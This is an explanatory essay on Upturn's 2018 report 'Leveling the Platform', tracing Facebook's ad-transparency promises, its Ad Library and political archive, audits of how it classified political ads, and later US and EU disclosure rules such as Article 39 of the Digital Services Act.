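# Upturn's "Leveling the Platform" (2018): what Facebook should disclose about paid ads

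## What Facebook promised after 2016 and what Upturn examined

*Leveling the Platform* is a May 2018 report by Aaron Rieke and Miranda Bogen on what Facebook should disclose about the ads it carries. They argue that transparency should extend beyond political ads to every message that anyone pays Facebook to distribute, including ads for housing, jobs, credit and drug treatment. In the preceding months, Facebook had promised more openness about ads after it found that Russian operatives had used them to stir up American voters around the 2016 presidential election. Rieke and Bogen compared those promises with the tools the company was building, and found the tools too weak for outsiders to hold advertisers accountable.

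Both authors worked at Upturn, a group in Washington, D.C., that studies how technology affects racial and economic equity. David Robinson and Harlan Yu founded it in 2011 as a consulting firm for nonprofits and foundations, and it became a nonprofit in 2017, according to Upturn's history. Rieke, a lawyer, was a managing director in 2018, and Bogen was a policy analyst. Rieke left in 2022 for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to Upturn's *Aaron Rieke* page. Bogen later worked on reducing bias in AI products at Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to ITIF's *Miranda Bogen* profile.

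### From the Russian ads to the political ad archive

In early September 2017, Facebook announced that it had found more than 3,000 ads from accounts that appeared to belong to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian firm known for its troll accounts. The ads ran in the US between 2015 and 2017. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the firm had used 470 fake accounts to buy the ads, which exploited divisions over race, guns and immigration. US law already required buyers of political ads on television to disclose who had paid for them. But no agency gave online political ads any real scrutiny, according to *Regulating the Most Accessible Marketplace of Ideas in History*, an article in the California Law Review.

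Facebook gave the ads to the special counsel investigating the election but at first refused to give them to Congress. Senator Mark Warner and other lawmakers objected, and on 21 September the company agreed to provide them. In *Facebook to Provide Congress With Ads Linked to Internet Research Agency*, its general counsel, Stretch (2017), explained that Facebook had hesitated because ads were user content, which it did not disclose lightly. This seems inconsistent with Facebook's own advertising policies, which classified ads as public information. Rieke and Bogen later used that classification.

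The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made the first promise. In a video quoted by AdExchanger, he said people would be able to visit an advertiser's page and see the ads it was currently running "to any audience on Facebook." Kaplan (2017), in *Improving Enforcement and Transparency of Ads on Facebook*, repeated the promise and explained that Facebook could not always catch bad ads in advance. It relied partly on people to report them and hoped that more visibility would bring more reports. Facebook delivered the Russian ads to congressional investigators on 2 October, and the House intelligence committee released them to the public in November 2017 and May 2018. Kim (2018), in *Uncover*, worked from a set of 3,519.

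Rob Goldman, Facebook's vice president for ads, gave the details on 27 October 2017 in *Update on Our Advertising Transparency and Authenticity Efforts*. A feature called View Ads would let anyone open any advertiser's page and see the ads it was currently running, whoever the intended audience was. Facebook would test the feature in Canada and bring it to the US by the summer of 2018, ahead of the midterm elections. It would disclose much more about ads related to US federal elections, in a searchable archive of current and past ads that would eventually cover four years. The archive would show the amount spent on each ad, the number of impressions (how many times Facebook showed it, counting repeat views by one person) and the age, location and gender of the people it reached.

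Early in 2018, ProPublica reporters tried the Canadian pilot through a virtual private network, which let them log in as if from Canada. To find an ad, they had to know which page was running it, go to that page, click a small tab and scroll through everything there. The tab did not show the target audience, and ads disappeared when a campaign ended. Airbnb's public policy arm, Airbnb Citizen, had run an ad before a Toronto council vote on short-term rentals, and a week after ProPublica collected the ad, it was gone from the page. The digital director of Canada's New Democratic Party told the reporters that parties were already using the feature to check rivals' ads. That is probably the best case for View Ads, since a party knows which pages to watch. Ben Scott of the think tank New America called the test "useless" against an unethical advertiser, because catching one would take an army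 of people constantly checking pages.

Goldman made the broadest promise in a tweet on 17 February 2018, the day after US prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency. He wrote that Facebook was making "all ads on the platform visible to anyone who cares to examine them." Frenkel (2018), who checked Goldman's claims for the New York Times, rated this one true but added that it was unclear whether the new measures would be effective. Rieke and Bogen judged Facebook by this tweet. That standard is demanding, because the formal announcements had promised only that people could look up one page's ads at a time, which View Ads let them do. But it was fair to hold the company to its broader language, because Goldman ran the ads business and Zuckerberg had written two weeks before the tweet that Facebook supported a law to make "all advertising more transparent."

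On 6 April 2018, Facebook announced in *Making Ads and Pages More Transparent* (Goldman and Himel, 2018) that its rules for election ads would also cover "issue ads," meaning ads on political topics under debate across the country. Buyers of either kind of ad would have to confirm their identity and location. In June, View Ads would become available worldwide and the archive would open.

The archive opened on 24 May, after Rieke and Bogen had published. According to the transcript of the press call, Facebook's *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads* (2018), it held US election and issue ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram from early May onward. Facebook would keep each ad for seven years, long enough to cover a senator's six-year term. It would show ranges for spending and impressions, along with the audience's age, gender and location. Facebook used a list of 20 issues to help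 decide which ads belonged in the archive. *Facebook Just Created a Giant Public Database of Online Political Ads* (Vanian, 2018) described an anti-immigration ad in the archive by John Rose, a candidate for Congress in Tennessee, which had drawn between 1,000 and 5,000 impressions, mostly from men aged 35 to 44.

The archive did not show whom Rose had tried to reach. When a reporter on the call asked about targeting, Rob Leathern, a product director, replied that figures on the people who "actually saw the ad" indicated its impact better than the advertiser's intent did. The archive excluded ads outside the political category, which the public could look for in View Ads.

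### How an ad reached people in 2018

Everything on Facebook started as a post from a profile. A user profile normally stood for one person, who could restrict who saw each post. A page was the public profile of a business, cause or celebrity, and its posts were mostly open to all. Rieke and Bogen put the numbers at roughly 2 billion users and 60 million pages. From November 2017, Facebook allowed only pages to buy ads, so that people could look up every ad on a page. But it did not require pages to disclose who ran them, so someone who traced an ad to a page might find only a name like Airbnb Citizen.

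Facebook's public policies did not define an ad, so Rieke and Bogen defined one as a post that has "at any time, been backed by money." They included "at any time" because a paid post could keep spreading without its label. Under paid distribution, Facebook showed a post to people in return for money and marked it "Sponsored" in small type. The label disappeared under organic distribution, which covered every other way of coming across the same post, such as a friend's share or a visit to the page. If a page pays to show a post to 1,000 people and they share it widely, millions more may see it at no charge to the page, with no way of knowing that the page paid to promote it. The Canadian pilot made this worse because it stopped listing an ad once the page stopped paying, even if people were still sharing it.

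Targeting was the advertiser's choice of who might see an ad. The simplest tools, which Facebook called core audiences, let an advertiser pick people by what they had put in their profiles (age, gender, location, employer, field of study) or by what Facebook had inferred from their behaviour. There were hundreds of inferred categories, including "Recent mortgage borrower," "Hispanic (US - Bilingual)" and likely interest in conservative political content. An advertiser could also upload a list of specific people, known as a custom audience. A shop might use its customers' email addresses, and a campaign might use the phone numbers of likely voters. Facebook matched scrambled versions of the entries to accounts and did not tell the advertiser which accounts had matched.

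A lookalike audience extended such a list to strangers. The advertiser chose a source audience with at least 100 people from one country, and Facebook's machine-learning software found others who resembled them, totaling between 1 and 10 percent of the target country's population. Facebook did not disclose how it judged resemblance, and it did not know which of the group's traits the advertiser wanted to match. Even so, Rieke and Bogen cite independent experiments in which the source audience's racial affinity or party leaning reappeared in the lookalike audience. According to an internal Facebook paper, the Trump campaign spent more than a quarter of its 2016 Facebook budget on custom and lookalike audiences, a significantly larger amount than the Clinton campaign spent.

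Facebook controlled the delivery of ads. An advertiser could target every adult in Ohio, but Facebook's software determined which of them saw the ad. ProPublica reporters, drawing on a project that collected political ads from readers, described an algorithm that showed ads to the people most likely to click, and said they could not determine its effects from outside the company. The people who saw an ad might therefore differ from those eligible to see it in ways the advertiser never chose. In 2018 Rieke and Bogen treated this mainly as a reason to publish data on both groups. Upturn later ran experiments to study the difference directly.

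### How the authors worked

Rieke and Bogen examined the interface that Facebook was piloting in Canada and tested its advertising tools and its APIs, which let computer programs query a database. They also read the technical documentation and legal terms, and interviewed researchers, advocates, archivists and journalists. They called their work the first rigorous, independent evaluation of Facebook's plans. ProPublica had examined the pilot earlier and found much the same faults, but its reporters had looked at the interface as a visitor would.

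Upturn also found evidence in the tools and documents that Facebook could do better with what it had. The company's API for marketers showed that it already kept copies of all ads, even after they stopped running. Its data policy classed ads as information available to anyone. But its terms banned automated data collection, even of public material, so a researcher who wrote a program to copy ads from the View Ads pages risked losing access to Facebook.

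Upturn could not test the political ad archive because it did not yet exist, so its comments rest on Facebook's announcements. One comment was out of date within weeks. Upturn had noted that Facebook made no commitment to open the archive to computer programs, but at the launch Leathern said the company was working on an API. Upturn also did not try to count abusive ads, and relied on lawsuits, testimony to Congress and press investigations for evidence of harm. These sources are enough to show that fraudulent rehab centres and discriminatory landlords were a real worry on Facebook, but not how common they were.

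### Transparency for the public

Most people who encountered ad transparency on Facebook saw it in their own news feed, as a "Sponsored" label and a "Why am I seeing this?" link to a short explanation. *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media* (Andreou and colleagues, 2018) had found these explanations incomplete. But Rieke and Bogen wanted a kind of transparency that even a perfect notice could not provide.

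A notice reaches only the person who gets the ad. ProPublica had reported in 2017 that dozens of major companies directed recruitment ads on Facebook only to younger people. Older workers excluded from such an ad receive no notice and do not know there is anything to complain about. The notice that younger workers receive is accurate, but it does not show them that the audience as a whole excludes older people. Kaplan hoped that more people would report improper ads, but readers who can recognize a false or offensive ad on sight still cannot tell from one ad who was left out.

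Outsiders had tried to get a broader view of Facebook's ads by asking volunteers to share the ones they saw. One research group, whose work appears in The Conversation's *Facebook’s ‘transparency’ efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*, built a browser extension that gathered 235,000 ads from more than 50,000 advertisers between March 2017 and August 2018. But these ads came from about 600 people, and millions of ads were running on Facebook at any given time.

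Rieke and Bogen concluded that disclosure should serve civil rights groups, journalists, regulators and academics, who investigate on the public's behalf. In one of their examples, some people had threatened to depress the US census count with misleading or frightening messages on social media. A civil rights group that could search all paid posts for "census" would find such messages quickly and could report them to Facebook, take them to the press or warn the communities concerned. The same access would let outsiders check how well Facebook enforced its own rules, which Rieke and Bogen thought necessary because the company had already struggled to apply them.

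Mark Surman, Mozilla's executive director, made the opposite complaint to ProPublica. He said an archive would interest journalists and researchers, but users needed the information next to the ad they were looking at. Rieke and Bogen called labels necessary, but argued that few people will ever study ads for themselves, so most of the protection has to come from organisations that do. Facebook could give those organisations usable data, but not the staff and money they would also need for the work.

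Rieke and Bogen made three recommendations about Facebook's ad data. They asked the company to make this data public through an API with a search function. They also asked it to provide a strong baseline of access to all ads, whether or not it had identified them as political. Finally, they asked it to disclose more about each ad's type, its reach (the number of different people who saw it at least once) and its audience, including how the advertiser had targeted it and who was actually shown it.

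## Searchable access to every ad, not only political ones

Millions of ads were running on Facebook on any given day in 2018, too many for anyone to read, and nobody knew in advance where the harmful ones would appear. Rieke and Bogen therefore asked Facebook to make every ad searchable.

### Finding the rehab ads

"Leveling the Platform" uses opioid counselling as one example. Eric Gold, an assistant attorney general of Massachusetts, told a House subcommittee in December 2017 that patient brokers, who earn money by steering people with addictions to treatment centres, solicited on social media, "including on Facebook." Because View Ads worked page by page, an investigator looking for such ads first had to work out which pages might be running them, by taking business names from other research or interviewing Facebook users. The investigator then had to read through each page by hand, and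 could not see campaigns that had ended, even if they had ended only the day before. A centre that no researcher or user had mentioned would not be on the investigator's list, so the tool was least useful for finding advertisers nobody had noticed yet.

A keyword search starts from the ads instead. An investigator can search for "opioid counselling" and see which pages are paying to promote it. With an API, a program can repeat the search every night, save the results before they disappear, and pick out pages that use the same wording under different names. A keyword search would still miss an ad whose text promised only "a fresh start" and whose other details were in an image. Rieke and Bogen proposed similar searches for the census threats and for "student loan" and "debt forgiveness," terms that might turn up debt-relief scams aimed at former students of for-profit colleges.

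Later work on the political archive showed that researchers can use a machine-readable collection to find patterns across pages. For *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, the New York University computer scientists Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy used the archive's API to gather about 3.7 million US ads and compared their text. They found 23 pages with names such as "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots" that promoted the same political content while each claimed to have paid for its own ads. Someone looking at only one of these pages would have seen what appeared to be a local community page. The researchers also found 13 pages selling questionable loans and "TrumpCare" health insurance, many under names that suggested local firms. Upturn had worried about consumer ads like these, and the researchers could find them only because the ads had ended up in the political archive.

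### Facebook already had the means

Rieke and Bogen argued that nothing technical or legal prevented Facebook from making every ad searchable. Facebook already kept finished ads and classed them as public, and for years it had run one API for software developers and another for marketers. It had also written the ban on automated collection itself and could change it. This is a good argument that a public search was feasible, though it leaves out what the search would cost to run and whether advertisers would object to rivals studying their campaigns.

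Upturn accepted that Facebook could forbid commercial use of the data and cap the number of queries a program could make, as long as the interface stayed open to wide public use.

Privacy was the harder objection in the spring of 2018. News reports had just revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users that an outside app had collected through Facebook's API. Facebook was closing such routes, which made it an awkward time for Rieke and Bogen to ask for a new one. They replied that they wanted data about pages, which are public and often commercial, and not user data or anything that might identify a user. That distinction holds for most ads, since a business that pays to reach strangers can hardly expect its message to stay private, but it is less clear for people who advertise under their own names.

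### Deciding what is political

Social Science One, a project that arranges academic access to Facebook data, reproduces an early version of the definition of a political ad that Facebook used to decide which ads went into its archive. An ad was political if it came from or was about a candidate or party, or if it related to an election, a ballot measure, or a "national legislative issue of public importance."

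The main problem with labelling political ads was deciding which issues counted. Rieke and Bogen argued that no list could capture every topic under political debate in the US, let alone around the world, and that choosing the topics was itself a political act. They also doubted that Facebook could apply a definition accurately, because it planned to rely on artificial intelligence and had already made mistakes with the simpler job of labelling ads for housing, employment and credit. Even a perfect label would have missed rehab fraud, aggressive recruitment for for-profit colleges and much anti-vaccination misinformation. Public access to all ads would let outsiders look for these harms and check whether Facebook was labelling political ads correctly.

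Edelson and her colleagues provided the first large test, covering the US archive from May 2018 to June 2019. They found that 68,879 pages, or 54.6 percent of those with ads in the archive, never named who had paid for any of their ads there. Most of these pages were small, and together they accounted for 5.4 percent of the ads and 2.4 percent of the spending. The advertisers had not declared these ads as political. Facebook caught the ads after they started running, took them down and archived them with the payer's name blank. The researchers could not count the ads that Facebook never caught, because those were missing from the archive.

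The researchers did find that the archive was unstable. Facebook had promised to keep ads in it for seven years, but 7,817 disappeared after the researchers had downloaded them. Some were from news publishers, which Facebook had exempted retroactively, and others were apparently ads whose sponsors had disputed the label. In a sample of the removed ads, most did not seem to belong in the archive, but a few came from candidates for office. The researchers also pointed out 46,210 ads that Facebook had left out by mistake, and Facebook restored them.

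Researchers needed the non-political ads as well to look for political ads that had been missed. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, collected 33.8 million ads of every kind that ran between July 2020 and February 2021. The team, from KU Leuven and NYU, tracked pages that had run at least one ad known to be political. Advertisers had properly declared most of the 4.2 million political ads, and the study's main figures cover the much smaller group that they had not declared.

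| Figure | Ads counted | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83% wrong decisions | 157,154 (40,191 wrongly detected as political, 116,963 missed) | 189,641 undeclared ads that Facebook or the researchers considered political |
| Precision of 0.45 | 32,487 correctly detected | 72,678 ads that Facebook detected |
| Recall of 0.22 | 32,487 correctly detected | 149,450 undeclared ads that were political |

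Facebook missed 4.5 percent of all political ads from clearly political pages worldwide, including the declared ones, and about 1 percent in the US, so the 83 percent does not mean that it mislabelled most political ads. The count also leaves out ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, and the company had reported rejecting about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US before the 2020 election. Edelson told GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, that enforcement had become "somewhat better" since 2016. Performance varied greatly between countries. In Malaysia, Facebook missed as many as 45 percent of the ads from obviously political pages, according to the *Summary of findings* that NYU's Cybersecurity for Democracy published alongside the audit.

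In other respects, the figures make Facebook look too good. Le Pochat and his colleagues counted missed ads only on the pages of parties, candidates and other clearly political bodies, where Facebook's rules required advertisers to declare every ad. They excluded charities, advocacy groups and businesses, whose ads someone has to judge one by one. They cite an earlier study of ads collected from volunteers, in which advertisers had failed to declare 4 percent of the "strong political" ads but 26 percent of the "marginally political" ones.

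Advertisers also have a reason to avoid the political label, since declaring an ad means proving their identity and naming who paid for it. After Facebook suspended US political ads following the 2020 election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones. If Facebook misses an undeclared political ad, it disappears from the public record once it stops running. An archive of all ads would keep it however the advertiser or Facebook had classified it, which seems to me the strongest argument for the second recommendation.

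### Better software and the same disagreement

Automated tools can now parse nuanced language, which Rieke and Bogen described in 2018 as a long way off. A 2026 language model can read an ad's wording, consider who is paying for it and apply a written definition. It would be unlikely to label a Las Vegas dealer's ad for new car models as political, as Facebook did in one example from Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*.

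Many of the failures the audit found did not involve language. In Brazil, Facebook missed 7,607 ads from candidates and parties in the 2020 municipal elections, although the advertisers had supplied registration numbers that Facebook could have checked against the official list. Le Pochat and colleagues note that their count of missed ads would have fallen to zero if Facebook had treated every ad from clearly political pages as political.

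The dispute over the definition is a separate problem, and the audit gives a rough idea of its size. To estimate precision, three of the researchers examined 300 US ads that Facebook had detected as political, applying Facebook's definition as closely as they could. They judged 65 to be political and 166 not, and could not agree on the other 69. Some of the disputed ads concerned the environment or food assistance, and it was unclear whether they sought "to influence public opinion," as the definition required. Others included politics only in passing, such as a property listing with a candidate's yard sign in the photograph.

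The precision of 0.45 counts all 69 disputed ads as correct detections. Counting them as mistakes lowers precision to 0.22, even though the software's detections are the same. The figure is also uncertain because the researchers applied their US result to detected ads worldwide. Someone would still have to choose how to read the definition, even if a better model could apply that reading more consistently than Facebook's system did.

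### Disputes over independent collection

Outside groups also collected ads themselves. In January 2019, Facebook changed its site in a way that stopped ProPublica's browser extension from recording the ads volunteers saw and the explanations that came with them. Similar tools from Mozilla and the British group Who Targets Me also stopped working. Facebook said it was enforcing its terms and protecting people from extensions that could expose their data.

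Two months later, as Facebook prepared to widen access to its political ad API, Mozilla and a group of independent researchers published a specification in Mozilla's *Facebook and Google* (2019). They asked for:

- all political and issue ads, without restrictions to topics or keywords chosen in advance
- the content of each ad, with details of its targeting and audience
- search by text, author and date, and bulk downloads fast enough to fetch a day's ads in under two hours
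- new ads within 24 hours and old ones going back ten years
- public access, with freedom to share the data

This was much more exact about function than anything in *Leveling the Platform*, but it covered fewer ads because it left out commercial ones. Facebook's API fell short even for political ads. Edelson and colleagues could search the archive by keyword or page but could not download all of it, and the API did not supply images or videos.

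The NYU group later ran its own extension, Ad Observer, which volunteers installed to share the ads they saw. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the Ad Library's API. Facebook said the extension scraped data in breach of its terms and gathered information about people who had not consented, and it cited its obligations under a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. A commission official replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which had reviewed the code, said the extension did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

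Facebook's general worry was reasonable, because an extension works inside a person's account, where friends' posts sit next to the ads, and the Cambridge Analytica data had come from an academic's app. But the same worry is an argument for an official API covering all ads, which would have given researchers the ads without access to anyone's news feed. The existing API left out ads that Facebook considered non-political, so the KU Leuven and NYU team scraped the Ad Library's website for its audit, while acknowledging that Facebook's terms might forbid it. The site loaded at most about 7,800 ads per page in one pass, even for advertisers with more than 50,000.

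### The Honest Ads Act and Article 39

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the main US proposal, the Honest Ads Act, in October 2017. It would require the largest platforms to keep a public file of political ads from anyone who spends more than $500 a year on them. Its sponsors have reintroduced it several times, but Congress has never passed it. Any version still pending will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. The bill would meet only part of Upturn's request because it, too, is limited to political ads, though it counts ads about national legislative issues as political.

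The European Union went further with Article 39 of its Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to publish a searchable archive of all the ads they show. The Act defines an ad by payment, whether its purpose is commercial or not, much as Rieke and Bogen did. The archive must have an API and allow searches that combine several criteria. Platforms must keep each ad's content, sponsor and payer there, with some data on targeting and reach, until a year after they last showed the ad. They may not include personal data about the people who saw it.

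According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), a service falls under these rules if about 10 percent of the EU's population uses it each month, and the European Commission can fine violators up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Amazon won a court order delaying its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order. Amazon has since lost its wider challenge to its designation as a very large platform and has appealed.

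Facebook's Ad Library gives fuller access to ads in the EU, where the law requires it, than in the US. Investigators can search every kind of ad shown in the EU, including those that stopped running within the past year, and can do so through an API. In the US, they can now search all running ads by keyword, which would have saved much of the work in the opioid example. But ordinary commercial ads disappear from the US library once they stop running, and the API does not cover them at all. The EU version is the full version of what Upturn asked for, so Meta was evidently able to build it.

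In October 2025 Meta stopped accepting political and social-issue ads in the EU, citing a new regulation on political advertising, so an ad's classification now determines whether it can run there. Because Article 39 covers ads of every kind, outsiders can still search the archive for political ads that Meta fails to identify.

The Commission's enforcement of Article 39 has so far centred on TikTok and X. In May 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok's archive lacked a comprehensive search and adequate information on ads' content, targeting and sponsors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over advertisement repository breach*. TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted that December. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital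 Services Act* gives deadlines of two to twelve months for meeting them.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The fine covered X's ad archive, its misleading blue checkmarks and its restrictions on researchers. X then promised better search, faster responses and more information about each ad, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X para cumplir el*. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X is trying to overturn the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency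 Case* reported that the US government would join the case on X's side. In September 2026 the Commission said it would defend the fine, according to El Plural's *Bruselas planta cara a EEUU y defenderá ante la Justicia la multa* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads, most of which a political ad archive would miss. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of such ads in the millions and their impressions in the EU in the billions. Many used AI-generated or manipulated content to make public figures appear to endorse investments. The finding rests on Meta's duty under the Act to assess and reduce risks, and Meta can still contest it. If the Commission is right, Rieke and Bogen were justified in looking beyond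 politics, but a searchable archive of all ads was not enough to keep the scams off the platform. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities and act on user reports, which outside investigators cannot do for it.

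## Data on whom an ad was aimed at and who saw it

An investigator with a searchable archive of every ad could find a company's job ads, but could not tell from their text and pictures whether older workers ever had a chance to see them. In their third recommendation, Rieke and Bogen therefore asked Facebook to publish data about each ad's reach, type and audience, "especially for ads that implicate important rights and public policies." They divided the data into seven kinds and listed what Facebook planned to publish for each and what they thought it should publish. The last column of the table describes the US Ad Library, based largely on the findings of Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024).

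| Data | Facebook's plan in 2018 | Upturn's request | US Ad Library now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Running ads; political ads for several years | All ads, for a reasonable time after they stop | Running ads; political ads for seven years |
| Category label | Political ads only | Political, housing, employment and credit ads, and others of public interest | Separate search categories for political, housing, employment and credit ads |
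| Reach | Impressions for political ads | Approximate reach of every ad | Range of impressions for political ads |
| Engagement | None | Number of reactions and shares for every ad, without data on individual users | None |
| Spending | Approximate amount for political ads | Approximate amount for every ad | Range for political ads |
| Targeting | None | More data for all ads, especially those that affect important rights | Weekly summary for each political advertiser |
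| Actual audience | Age, gender and location for political ads | Demographics for all ads, especially those that affect important rights | Age, gender and location for political ads |

Facebook still publishes little more about ordinary commercial ads in the US than it planned to in 2018. In the EU, however, Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires it to publish some targeting and reach data.

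### Finding the ads that matter

Donald Trump's campaign boasted of running 50,000 different ads a day, and Sapiezynski and colleagues cite a figure of up to 175,000 variants. Campaigns that work this way test small changes in wording or pictures, then spend most of their money on the versions that do best. A complete list of the 50,000 ads would not distinguish the few that many people saw from the thousands that the campaign tried briefly and dropped.

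Facebook planned to publish impressions for political ads, which are less useful than reach because they include repeat views. Spending figures reveal big campaigns but not an ad that a page promotes cheaply and users then share for free. Partly for this reason, Rieke and Bogen asked for counts of reactions and shares.

Facebook already had the category labels. Since late 2016, its software had identified ads for housing, employment and credit so that the company could restrict some of their targeting and require advertisers to agree to its antidiscrimination policies. Publishing the labels would have saved researchers from building their own classifiers and let them report mistakes. For example, Facebook had flagged ads about ProPublica's journalism as offers of employment, credit or housing.

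### Intent and outcome

Targeting data shows what the advertiser intended. Facebook had acknowledged that the "combination of an ad's message and its targeting can be pernicious." After ProPublica and the New York Times reported on recruitment ads targeted by age, Facebook's vice president for ads argued that they were acceptable if the employer's campaign was "broadly based and inclusive, not simply focused on a particular age group." Such a campaign might include one ad aimed at people under 35 and another aimed at people over 50. Outsiders can test Facebook's defence only if they can see the targeting of all the employer's ads together.

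Rieke and Bogen proposed that Facebook publish the categories an advertiser had picked and note when it had used a custom list or a lookalike audience. An investigator could learn little from that note. A custom list might contain every registered voter in a city or only the men on a company's payroll, and Facebook cannot publish it without exposing the people on it and the advertiser's business records. A lookalike audience rests on more correlations than Facebook could disclose without the same problems. Rieke and Bogen concluded that the demographics of the people who saw the ad may be the only way for the public to assess these audiences.

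Suppose an employer advertises warehouse jobs to all adults in a city, and Facebook shows the ad to 10,000 people, of whom 8,000 are men. An investigator who had only the targeting data would see that the employer had excluded nobody, and would probably look no further. If the investigator had only the delivery data, they would see that most viewers were men and might wrongly accuse the employer of targeting men.

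Capozzi and colleagues (2020), researchers in Italy, found in *Facebook Ads* that political ads about immigration went disproportionately to older people and men. Without targeting data, they could not tell whether parties had targeted these groups or whether the groups had received more of the ads because they engaged with them more.

With both kinds of data, the investigator in the warehouse example would know that the employer had not targeted men but that men had seen most of the ads. She would still need to know who was eligible to see them. If the eligible audience was 50,000 men and 50,000 women, the ad reached 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women, so a man was four times as likely to see it. If the audience was 80,000 men and 20,000 women, the ad reached 10 percent of each, and delivery added no skew. The second case is unlikely for an ad open to every adult, but plausible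 if the employer limits the audience to people interested in something like forklifts.

Even the fourfold difference could have several causes. Facebook's software may have predicted that men would click more often, or other advertisers may have bid more for women's attention. Separating these causes requires controlled experiments, and Upturn's researchers later helped run some.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the eligible audience from the tools Facebook gives advertisers. *Clandestino or Rifugiato* (2021), another study of Italian migration ads, compared the age and gender of each party's viewers with those of the potential audience on the platform. This method fails when an advertiser targets a custom list, because only the advertiser and Facebook know who is on it.

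### The nuclear power ad

The political archive did not show how ads were targeted. ProPublica learned from its volunteers' browser extension that a group called Nuclear Matters had aimed an ad about the environmental benefits of nuclear power at people interested in veganism. Nobody could have worked this out from the archive's figures on viewers.

At the launch, Rob Leathern had stated Facebook's position that those figures revealed more than the advertiser's intent did. That is a fair answer for the warehouse ad, where the outcome looks harmful even though the employer's intent does not. It is a poor answer for the nuclear ad. It is also a poor answer for racial discrimination, because the figures do not include race. ProPublica had found that Facebook was still approving housing ads that excluded African Americans almost a year after ProPublica first reported the problem. An investigator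 would have seen that exclusion at once in the targeting data but could easily have missed it in a table of viewers' ages and genders.

Both kinds of data carry a privacy risk when the audience is small. If an ad reached six people in one town and the breakdown showed a single woman over 65, her neighbours might guess who she was, and published targeting could then reveal what Facebook had inferred about her. Rieke and Bogen expected targeting to be the most contentious of the seven kinds of data. As compromises, they suggested that Facebook could disclose targeting only for the most important types of ads, or make people who wanted the details accept stricter contracts. They also asked for approximate rather than exact figures on reach and spending. The first compromise would again require someone to decide which ads are important, which Facebook had trouble doing for political ads.

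### What Facebook released

By January 2021, Facebook had moved away from Leathern's position. Schiff (2021) wrote in *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* that academics in particular had told the company they needed to know how advertisers chose their audiences. From February, approved researchers could study the targeting of more than 1.65 million political and issue ads from the three months before the 2020 US election.

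*Introducing new election-related ad data sets for researchers* (Jagadeesh, Raje and colleagues, 2021) described what Facebook included in the data. For each ad, researchers could see the locations, demographics, interests and behaviours the advertiser selected, and whether it used them to include or exclude people. Facebook marked custom audiences that came from a customer list but did not release the lists. It left out ads with fewer than 100 impressions to protect privacy, which also removed the smallest test versions of large campaigns. The accompanying data included an estimate of how many people were eligible to see each ad but not of how many were men or women, the figure missing from the warehouse example.

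In May 2022 the company, by then called Meta, extended the dataset to political and issue ads run since August 2020 in more than 120 countries. Meta updates it monthly, and approved researchers must work with it inside a secure system. In its documentation, Meta acknowledges errors in how the first release recorded custom and lookalike audiences, the two targeting tools that outsiders already found hardest to assess. For ads created before November 2021, this information may be missing if the advertiser later deleted the audience.

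Since 2022, the public Ad Library has summarized each political advertiser's targeting. It lists the criteria the advertiser used in a given week, how many ads used each one and what share of the budget went to those ads. Sapiezynski and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this format with an advertiser that runs two ads and targets people interested in NPR, the public radio network, and people interested in *Duck Dynasty*, a reality show popular with conservatives. The summary is the same whether the advertiser sent each group a different message or sent both groups the same one. ProPublica could make its point about the nuclear ad because it had both the ad's message and its targeting.

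### Proxies in the 2022 midterms

Researchers could still use the summaries for a large study. In January 2022, Meta removed targeting options that referred to political affiliation, race, religion and other sensitive subjects. Sapiezynski and his colleagues wanted to know whether political advertisers had switched to proxies, innocuous interests that are much more common in one group than another. They collected the summaries of 22,479 advertising accounts for the month before the 2022 midterm elections.

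To measure each interest, they took voter records from seven southern states and uploaded separate custom audiences of Democrats, Republicans, and white, Black and Hispanic voters. Meta's planning tool for advertisers estimated how many people in each audience shared the interest, so the researchers did not have to run any ads. They then calculated a skew:

$$S = \frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that have the interest. The tool estimated that 12.3 percent of the Republicans and 5.2 percent of the Democrats had an interest in the rock musician Ted Nugent, which gives a skew of 0.40. A score of 1 would mean that only Republicans had the interest, and −1 that only Democrats did.

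Political advertisers spent about $3 million on ads that excluded people interested in Nugent and $3.7 million on ads that excluded fans of Kid Rock, another musician who supports Republicans. They spent $1.5 million on ads aimed at people interested in *Love & Hip Hop*, a reality show that skews strongly toward Black users. Of the interests that Republican-leaning accounts used, 46.7 percent skewed Republican and 9.6 percent skewed Democratic. Democratic-leaning accounts also favoured interests that skewed Democratic, though less heavily.

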